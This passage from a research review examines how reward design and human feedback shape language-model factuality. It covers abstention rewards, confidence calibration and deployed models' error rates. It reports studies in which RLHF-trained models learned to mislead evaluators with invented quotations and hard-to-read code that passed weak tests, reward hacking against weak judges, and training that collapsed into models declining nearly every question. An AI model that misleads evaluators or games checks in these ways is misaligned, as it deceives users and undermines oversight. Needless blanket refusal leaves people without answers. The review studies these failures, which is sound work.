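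The two-valued reward gives another rough estimate of how many right answers a model loses by declining. When given documents, the model trained with this reward answered 7.8 percentage points more of the questions correctly than the model trained with TruthRL, which declined 36.8% of them. If most of the difference comes from the declined questions, the TruthRL model could have answered about one in five of those correctly.

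Teaching a model to refuse by imitation can make it decline far too many questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unlike the training questions, the original Llama 3.1 8B got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning, an imitation method, it declined 91.3% of them and got only 2.4% right. TruthRL's model still answered most of these unfamiliar questions, declining 2.7% and getting 84.6% right.

The clearest case of a model answering more questions correctly, rather than just declining more often, comes from CRAG questions that name the possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?". After TruthRL, wrong answers to these questions fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9% and refusals from 10.7% to 14.6%. The rise in correct answers accounts for more than four fifths of the fall in wrong ones. The percentages suggest that there were only about 100 such questions,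 so the exact figures are uncertain. It makes sense that the model improved most here, because the prompt contains both candidates and the documents often contain the facts needed to choose between them.

### When training collapses into silence

TruthRL depends on a checker that recognizes correct answers. When the researchers replaced the language model judge with simple rules, the trained model declined to answer about 96% of the questions and got the rest wrong, probably because the rules rejected too many correct answers. For example, one reference answer says that the singer Lizzo "has never won the Grammy Award for Album of the Year". The model correctly answered "0", and the language model judge accepted this, but the wording doesn't match the reference.

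A checker that rejects correct answers encourages the model to decline even when it is probably right. Suppose the checker accepts a right answer with probability a and rejects every wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is 2pa − 1 for answering and 0 for declining. With a perfect checker, answering is better when p is above 50%. If the checker accepts 80% of right answers, the threshold rises to 62.5%. If it accepts only half of them, answering is never better than declining, even when the model is certain. The earlier calculation showed the opposite effect for an evaluator that misses errors, which encourages bluffing.

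Collapse can also happen with a sound checker. *KARL* (2026) found that with fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, a model can start declining too much early in training and never recover. At that stage, many groups of sampled answers contain only wrong and declined ones, and in those groups declining always earns the higher reward. Once the model declines every time, all the rewards in a group are equal, so it learns nothing more and keeps declining, even on questions it could have learned to answer.

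*TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for declining to answer that depends on how often the model's attempts at the question succeed. Declining earns 1 if all attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The break-even point is still 50%, but the reward gives the model a stronger incentive to attempt questions it can answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also cautions that TruthRL's gains may not carry over to other experiments, which differ in data, checkers and training settings.

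### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of declining to answer, a model can give its best answer and estimate the probability that it is right. Training a model to do this requires a score that it can't improve by overstating or understating its confidence. The Brier score, introduced in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is one such score. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

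Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, its penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when it is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong. These are the average penalties for four possible statements:

| Stated confidence | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

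If a model's stated confidence is q and its true chance of being right is p, its average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Changing q doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero only when q equals p.

But a model also chooses its answer, so if the Brier score were the whole reward, it could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Something similar seems to have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). After training on maths problems with the Brier score as the reward, Qwen3-4B declined to answer about 99% of the time, up from 3% before.

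Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fixed this by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier score.

If the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49, one with a 40% chance averages 0.16, and a deliberately wrong one gets 0. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

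The logarithmic score, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, also rewards honest confidence, but it doesn't work in this formula because its penalties have no limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, could use the logarithmic score safely because they trained only the model's stated confidence. The model first writes its answer, then states its confidence as a number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards the model only for the number, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer.

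The table shows accuracy and calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points) for both studies. Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues used Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Before: right / calibration error | Rewarded for correctness only | Rewarded for honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards* | | | |
| HotpotQA (trained on it) | 39.7 / 53 | 63.0 / 37 | 62.1 / 3 |
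| Six other tests | 53.3 / 40 | 53.9 / 46 | 56.2 / 21 |
| Maths (separate training) | 56.1 / 39 | 72.9 / 26 | 72.7 / 10 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | | | |
| TriviaQA (trained on it) | 63.1 / 35 | – | 63.1 / 2 |
| Medical exam questions | 50.7 / 45 | – | 51.6 / 11 |
| Common-sense questions | 68.6 / 28 | – | 71.6 / 29 |

On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' reward gave almost the same accuracy as a reward for correctness alone, and it nearly eliminated the calibration error. The point for correct answers produced the gain in accuracy, and the Brier term improved calibration. The training questions were well suited to teaching calibration because the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them. The model often had to answer without enough information, and it could learn to recognize when this was the case.

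*Rewarding Doubt* kept accuracy flat by design, so it shows that a model can learn to report how reliable its answers are without the answers becoming more accurate. The model's stated confidence also became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% of the time before training and 86% afterwards, counting ties as half. On the common-sense questions, this figure rose from 54% to 64%, although the calibration error didn't improve.

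Most of the improvement comes from the reward, and a smaller part comes from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to do this, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model rewarded for honest confidence had an error of only 9 points even when told to skip this step. Stated confidence can also lead to more correct answers. When the model answered a question several times, weighting each answer by its confidence gave better results than a majority vote.

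*TruthRL* correctly objects that even a perfectly calibrated model gives wrong answers if it always answers. But a stated confidence lets the reader choose how much risk to accept, whereas TruthRL fixes the threshold at 50% during training. A user could ignore any answer below 90% on a medical question and accept one at 40% on a quiz. This only works if the stated confidence is accurate on the user's own questions, and a calibration error of 21 points on unfamiliar tests is too large for a 90% cut-off to be reliable. On such tests, Damani and colleagues' model also sometimes gave several contradictory answers to the same question, with confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

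## Experiments on when evaluators can tell right from wrong

Raters could often tell whether an answer was supported when they only had to compare a short claim with a quotation. In other experiments, many evaluators approved wrong answers when they had to judge long passages, programs or confident prose. These mistaken approvals are the main evidence that feedback makes models more convincing without making them more correct.

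### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small, 7-billion-parameter models. Llama 2 7B answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs for APPS, a set of difficult coding exercises. An answer counted as right if it matched the one that three to five readers had settled on without a time limit, and a program if it passed all of the exercise's tests (34 on average).

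To imitate feedback from fallible people, the researchers did not use these known answers as the reward. For the passage questions, they trained a "task-specific" reward model on human verdicts on arguments about such questions, and a "general" one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies. For programs, they first studied how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the exercise's two easiest tests.

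They then hired people to judge the models' outputs from before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers to passage questions. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging. On passage questions, a correct verdict doubled their pay.

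| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts by evaluators | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased the number of correct answers in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise in that row comes from how the wrong answers looked. In the first column, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

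Even before reinforcement learning, these evaluators would have been poor trainers. About half of the passage answers were right and 42.9% of verdicts were wrong, so the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong answers (a − b in the earlier formula) was about 0.14. The gap would have to exceed 0.5 for accuracy to raise approval more than persuasion does.

The result doesn't seem to come from a few gullible or lazy evaluators. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, depending on the task and reward. Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

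The evaluators' comments suggest how the models misled them. Both versions of the passage model invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions defended the same wrong option. The earlier model gave a loose argument about subscriptions. The trained model gave what looked like quotations, full of economic figures for Britain, the United States and Australia, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics. The earlier model also sometimes switched from one option to the other partway through its argument, which made its mistakes easy to spot, while the trained model argued consistently for its choice.

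### Rewarding the true answer instead

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with an oracle reward. The passage model earned a reward only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. People judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions on each task. Both models became more accurate, and the rate at which evaluators approved wrong outputs rose far less than it had with the original rewards.

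The harm therefore came from the gap between the reward and the truth, not from reinforcement learning by itself. The appendix also shows that approval rose only slightly, or fell, even though more of the answers were correct. A developer who went by approval alone would have chosen models that had become more persuasive over those that had become more accurate.

The passage questions support this less well than the other task does. On those questions, the oracle reward didn't depend on the model's argument, so training didn't encourage good arguments. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. They approved fewer wrong answers partly because the explanations were poor, which must also have reduced approval of right answers.

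The programs make a cleaner comparison because the main difference between the two rewards was that one used two easy tests and the other used all the tests. With the full set, the model wrote more correct programs and evaluators became better calibrated. This suggests that a stricter check of the same kind would have prevented much of the problem.

### What the model and its reward model could see

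The three-minute limit, which is very little time to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens, applied only to the evaluators who tested the models. The verdicts used to train the task-specific reward model came from an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which people could take as long as they liked. Labels made without a time limit gave no visible protection, since evaluators approved wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often after training with that reward model, about the same increase as with the general one.

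A better explanation is that the model's input lacked the text needed to answer the questions. The paper's list of training data gives only the question and the answer options as the passage model's input. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that the model also received the passage, but only its opening, because the program cut each prompt to 482 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text contained enough information to settle each question, it answered no in about 86–88% of cases.

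The reward models scored arguments about a story without access to any of its text, so they could not detect invented quotations. Even perfect human labels would have been of little use. If people had correctly approved an argument because the story does describe a character as an alien, a reward model without access to the story could learn only what approved arguments tend to look like. It would then give a high score to any argument with a clear claim and a fitting quotation, whether or not the argument is true.

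Chandna and colleagues first reran the original experiment with the general reward and again found that the reward rose while accuracy fell. Their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. The pre-reinforcement-learning model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that can't work out the answer does no worse by always choosing the same letter, and training can then focus entirely on its argument.

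They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had gone from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. The same kind of reward, learned from people's general preferences, thus produced many more correct answers once the model could find the answer and the reward model could check it.

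To separate the effects, the researchers kept the new model and prompt but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text was essential to the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so they count this run as free of reward hacking, which means raising the training score without getting better at the task. This test is generous, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat would pass it, and that is the outcome Wen and colleagues warned about. The run also contradicts the re-examination's summary, where the researchers attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The hacking did not return when they removed the text again, so the change of model or prompt must have mattered too.

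Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's wrong answers would have misled people less. The model may have become more accurate while its remaining errors became more convincing.

Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this and presents the training as a standard procedure. Wen and colleagues' explanation is somewhat convincing for the evaluators, because people who rate chatbots do approve claims about documents they haven't read. It is less convincing for the model, because a developer who wanted correct answers about a text would let the model read it.

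The programming result is harder to dismiss. The code also cut off the longer exercises, but only about 30–35% of them. It limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But the oracle reward made the programs more accurate, so if that run had the same limits, they can't explain why the model didn't improve under the weaker reward.

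Neither side disputes that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in deployed products trained on users' reactions. They question how large the effect is when developers use paid annotators and a sound setup, and the passage results now provide little evidence on that point.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied evaluators without training a model on their judgements. They had paid online workers assess responses to requests for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to instructions. One group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each response contained.

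The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors, and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt, lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would learn that declining to answer is worse than answering wrongly, the opposite of what it would learn from TruthRL's reward. The estimate for factual errors may be too low, though, because it relies on crowdworkers, who missed most of these errors.

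A second experiment showed how many errors crowdworkers missed. The researchers gave each model a hidden instruction about tone. One told it to sound cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 for each kind of error. The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one factual error, excluding refusals.

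| Tone | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers' rate was a little over half the researchers' rate for cautious responses, a fifth for ordinary ones and less than a tenth for assertive ones. The two groups also ranked the three tones in opposite orders of accuracy. A developer who used the crowdworkers' marks to choose the most accurate tone would have picked the assertive one, which was the least accurate by the researchers' count.

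If the researchers' sample was spread evenly over the experiment's five styles, each of their rates is based on about 60 responses, and only two or three responses separate 20.3% from 24.6%. That difference could be due to chance, but the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is far too large for that. The researchers also warn that their own marks were not strictly unbiased. Cautious responses had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

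Complicated language didn't have the same effect. When other hidden instructions asked for simple words, the crowdworkers found factual errors in about 5% of the responses, while the researchers found them in 25.0%. When the instructions asked for technical terms, the figures were about 4% and 18.6%. So evaluators missed most errors in any style, but confidence in particular made them miss more.

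Crowdworkers' general impressions of a response also influenced their judgments of its accuracy. To test attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly called these responses irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often. They did this even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request, apparently because people who dislike a response expect errors in it and so find them.

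Assertive responses also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that people reward assertiveness, since good responses may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues looked for signs that models had learned the preference in training. At the same quality score, responses from Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, were more assertive than those from Cohere's commercial model Command 52B, which was fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The two models differ in size, data and developer, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. But the comparison shows that a model can earn high scores with less assertive responses.

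### Critics, debates and detectors

If evaluators miss errors because nothing draws their attention to them, another model could point out the errors, as a critic or as an opponent in the kind of debate that the WebGPT and GopherCite papers proposed.

Early tests on people gave mixed results, according to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people judge short debates between other people about QuALITY questions, and the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that it helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as the text of the story. Another 2024 study found more mixed results when the judge had the same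 information as the debaters, and so had less to learn from them.

Those studies measured verdicts on finished debates. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on debate verdicts, though their judge was a language model instead of a person. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The trained model was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

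In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes were in favour, the reward was 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote an objection of at most 150 words before the judge voted. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's, or 0.25 in this example. The solver could still gain by fooling the judge, but only if the critic failed to find or explain the mistake.

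| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. This gain of two percentage points is modest, and the researchers consider what happened later in training more important. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell from its peak, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With a critic, both accuracy and the quality of the verdicts held up much longer. A developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is valuable.

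Slower learning may explain some of the delay, but it can't explain the higher peak. The researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a quarter for the debates, and only half of the debate training went into writing solutions. A model that changes more slowly will take longer to find the judge's weaknesses.

An even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but an extra round in which the solver answered the critic offset this. The critic could also exploit the judge's bias toward longer objections. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer and it soon won on almost all problems, so it must have persuaded the judge to reject correct answers as well as incorrect ones. The word limit stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining some mistakes properly.

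An evaluator with a critic still has to decide whom to believe, and a bad critic can leave the evaluator worse off than no critic. In an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that Kenton and colleagues describe, solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with false objections. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

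Critics also need to be tested on the kind of error that training produces. Wen and colleagues point out that most methods for helping evaluators, whether critiques, test cases or debates, have not been tested on subtle, misleading errors. They cite Saunders and colleagues' (2022) work on model-written critiques as an exception.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had been nearly perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but on programs from their RLHF model, the detector did little better than guessing. It was built from two short sentences in which an assistant says whether it is helpful, so it had learned something about intent, which may play no part in an ordinary mistake. The probes in *Features as Rewards* were more useful, but they were trained on fact-checked claims.

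### Conditions for reliable approval

Seeing the source helps evaluators only if they compare the answer with it. Many of Hosking and colleagues' requests included the relevant material, such as the news article to summarize. The researchers found that 15.2% of ordinary responses misrepresented the request or the material in it, while the crowdworkers found such errors in 5.0%. For assertive responses, the figures were 19.3% and 2.6%. The crowdworkers therefore did only slightly better with the evidence on the page than on general facts, which the instructions told them to look up online. Wen and colleagues' readers also had the whole passage, whereas GopherCite's raters, who did better, had a short quotation to compare with a short answer. Evaluators seem to do better when they have less to read to check a claim.

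That makes time important, although none of these experiments varied time alone. The readers who set the correct answers for QuALITY had no time limit. Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes, and they disagreed with those answers more than 40% of the time even before the model had learned to persuade them. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking two responses for errors, and the typical crowdworker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes for both responses, including any searches. The two postgraduates who checked *HalluHard*'s citations spent roughly five minutes on each claim. Ordinary preference data is collected at closer to the crowdworkers' pace. Wen and colleagues suggest that anonymous users of rating sites may spend about a minute.

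There is only limited evidence that expertise helps evaluators tell right from wrong. Hosking and his colleagues found about five times as many factual errors in ordinary responses as their crowdworkers did, but they were also working carefully on their own experiment, so it is hard to separate the effect of skill from that of effort. Wen and colleagues trained and screened their evaluators, dropping 10 of 45 readers and half of the 20 programmers they first hired, but those who remained were still misled. They did not compare people of different ability. The clearest evidence that ability matters comes from Kenton and colleagues' work with AI judges, in which the model exploited a weaker judge sooner.

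Some answers are easier to check because of how they are written. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, both versions of the model wrote a wrong program for the same exercise. The earlier version put the central test into a separate, clearly named function, where evaluators could see the mistake, and they rejected the program. The trained version used nested loops and conditions without a separate function, so evaluators gave up following the logic and wrote their own tests, all of which the program passed. On the exercise's full set of tests, it passed only 26.8%, while the rejected program passed 58.3%. Across all the wrong programs, those from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more complicated structure. A reward for passing a few tests doesn't encourage readable code, so a developer who wants people to check programs has to reward readability separately or run more tests.

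Outside help has improved evaluators' verdicts when it gave them something new, such as a passage they hadn't read or a mistake they couldn't have found. The help also has to be hard to abuse. Citation systems make abuse harder by copying quotations exactly from the page, and Kenton and colleagues did so with a word limit. Their evidence comes from mathematics, where a critic can point to a particular faulty step, but an objection to a claim about history or medicine may itself need checking.

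The last condition is that the model has the information it needs to answer correctly, since otherwise it can win approval only through presentation. The best evidence comes from Chandna and colleagues, who found that accuracy stayed near chance with the shortened stories but rose by 23 points with the full ones. TruthRL's results for Llama 3.1 8B with and without documents fit the same pattern.

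## Error rates of deployed models

Many recent models make fewer factual errors than the ones they replaced, but it is rarely possible to tell how much of the improvement comes from feedback. Researchers studying feedback training usually try to hold the rest of the model fixed, but a company releasing a new version may change the pretraining text, the model size, the feedback and the amount of reasoning before each answer all at once.

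### GPT-6.1 Terra and its predecessor

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a lower-cost model, in October 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* calls it a significant step up in factuality. On AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 Terra reportedly gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 38% for GPT-6.1 Terra. Accuracy reportedly rose by only two percentage points.

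The rate covers only the questions that each model did not get right, so a fall of 50 points may not mean a large gain in knowledge. Converting the rate into a share of all questions requires the model's accuracy. The table gives this share, in percent, for three possible accuracies of GPT-5.6 Terra. The last column includes partly right answers, which Artificial Analysis counts separately from wrong ones.

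| GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy | GPT-6.1 Terra's accuracy | Wrong: old → new | Declined or partly right: old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 | 61.6 → 25.8 | 8.4 → 42.2 |
| 40 | 42 | 52.8 → 22.0 | 7.2 → 36.0 |
| 50 | 52 | 44.0 → 18.2 | 6.0 → 29.8 |

In every row, errors fall by more than half, but new right answers account for only 6–8% of the fall. The rest comes from questions that the new model declined or answered only in part. Even if Terra had matched the best model on the test, which gets 68% right, right answers would explain only about a ninth of the fall in errors.

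The successor to GPT-5.6 Terra seems to have declined mainly questions it would have answered wrongly. Its accuracy rose to 42%, whereas declining more questions at random would have lowered accuracy from 40% to about 28%. The newer model is therefore more useful to anyone who would otherwise act on a wrong answer, although it gives them few additional facts.

### OpenAI's test with difficult prompts

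OpenAI also tested both models on an internal set of prompts that tend to induce errors. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* gives the new model's error rates and how much lower they are than the old model's. Adding the difference to the new model's rate at maximum effort gives the old model's rate at that setting.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | Relative fall |
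|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% | 69% |
| Maximum | 22.3% | 4.3% | 81% |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it replies. Raising it from low to maximum cut the old model's error rate by 58% without retraining. Comparing the old model at low effort with the new one at maximum effort would give a fall of 92%, which is misleading because it includes the effect of the setting. The setting can't explain the whole gain, though, because the new model made fewer errors at low effort than the old one did at maximum effort.

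Adnkronos' *Al via GPT-6.1 Terra tra riduzione dei costi ed efficienza* describes the figures as the share of responses that contain factual errors. By that measure, a long response with one mistake counts the same as a response that is wrong throughout, and a model can lower its error rate by writing less or declining to answer. Neither news report names the grader or gives the number of correct claims, so readers can't separate the effect of better knowledge from that of greater caution, although they can with the AA-Omniscience results.

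The choice of prompts may also favour the newer model. If OpenAI collected them by looking for mistakes that earlier models made, those models were bound to do badly. GPT-3 had the same disadvantage on *TruthfulQA*. The same problem could arise in the test on user-flagged cases in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for Terra, because people mostly flag responses that have gone wrong. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the result on difficult prompts is specific to that benchmark and may differ in everyday conversations.

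### More right answers or fewer guesses

GPT-6.1 Sol, a more expensive OpenAI model that replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, improved in a different way. Almost all the fall in errors came from the new model getting more questions right. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by eight percentage points, and that the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't get right fell from 60% to 54%. If GPT-6 Sol got 50% of the questions right, wrong answers fell from 30.0% to 22.7% of all questions, while declined or partly right answers hardly changed, from 20.0% to 19.3%. Starting accuracies of 40% or 60% give nearly the same result.

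Sol gained eight right answers per 100 questions and Terra gained two. But Terra's published "hallucination rate" fell by 50 points and Sol's by 6, so anyone who looked only at that rate would probably think Terra had improved far more.

The earlier comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA resembles Terra's. A table in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document that reports the model's safety tests, treats gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. Accuracy hardly changed between them, but the wrong-when-not-right rate fell from 99% to 33%. The successor was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini. If o4-mini had declined half the questions at random, it would have got only about 12% of all questions right. If a right answer earns one point, the two models score the same when each wrong answer loses 0.04 points, and the successor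 scores higher with any larger penalty.

Google's models followed the same pattern between late 2025 and April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of questions right and about 41% wrong, for a score of 13 (right minus wrong). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes its lead mainly to accuracy. By April its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 33, according to figures from Jackson and colleagues, who run the test. It wasn't among the three most accurate entries, so it got at most about 56% right and, given its score, at most about 23% wrong. Errors therefore fell by at least about 18 points, while right answers rose by at most about two.

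The best models of October 2026 reach high scores in different ways. Artificial Analysis ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a score of 54. When Carbon doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer 11% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy and a score of 46. The percentages below are shares of all questions, calculated from these figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
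|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

Claude gives nine more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini, but also 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice when a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, as in a quiz with light penalties. Gemini would usually be safer for medical questions.

Ranking models by wrong-when-not-right rate alone can put very weak ones first. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters and wasn't among the leaders on accuracy or the combined score.

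Scores from different dates should also be compared with care, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores without any change in the models. Developers could have trained on the 600 questions that the company published at launch (Artificial Analysis, 2025), but this is less of a concern because, across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones.

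### Newer models that made more errors

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, reported that both reasoning models gave a larger share of wrong answers than an older one, o1. The test was PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people. The table gives the published percentages of right and wrong answers, with the remainder in the last column.

| | Right | Wrong | Neither |
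|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |

The error rate doubled from o1 to o3 and tripled from o1 to o4-mini. OpenAI explained that o3 tends to make more claims overall, which increases the number of both accurate and inaccurate claims. Consistent with this, the table shows that o3 answered 29 more questions per 100 than o1, adding 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. About two fifths of these additional answers were right, compared with about three quarters of o1's answers.

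OpenAI noted that smaller models such as o4-mini know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Knowing less explains why o4-mini answered fewer questions correctly than o1, but it could have declined to answer more often and instead declined less often. OpenAI said more research was needed to understand the cause of the results.

Feedback could have contributed to the change from o1 to o3, since rewarding only correct answers had much the same effect on Llama 3.1 8B in the *TruthRL* experiment when the model answered from memory. A different instruction about when to answer could also explain the change, and the published scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

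GPT-5.1 was a smaller step backwards. Aigazine's summary of a later OpenAI system card gives these error rates for the "Thinking" versions of three models on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

| | Wrong claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2 reduced hallucinations by roughly 30 to 40%. Responses with a major error were 34% less common than with GPT-5.1, but only 21% less common than with GPT-5. Part of the advertised reduction therefore reversed an increase in errors from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

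### Company tests

Companies can test their models on the kinds of requests users send. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares two GPT-5 models with their predecessors and, unusually, includes the number of correct claims. The last column below is an estimate based on the other figures.

| | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
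|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |

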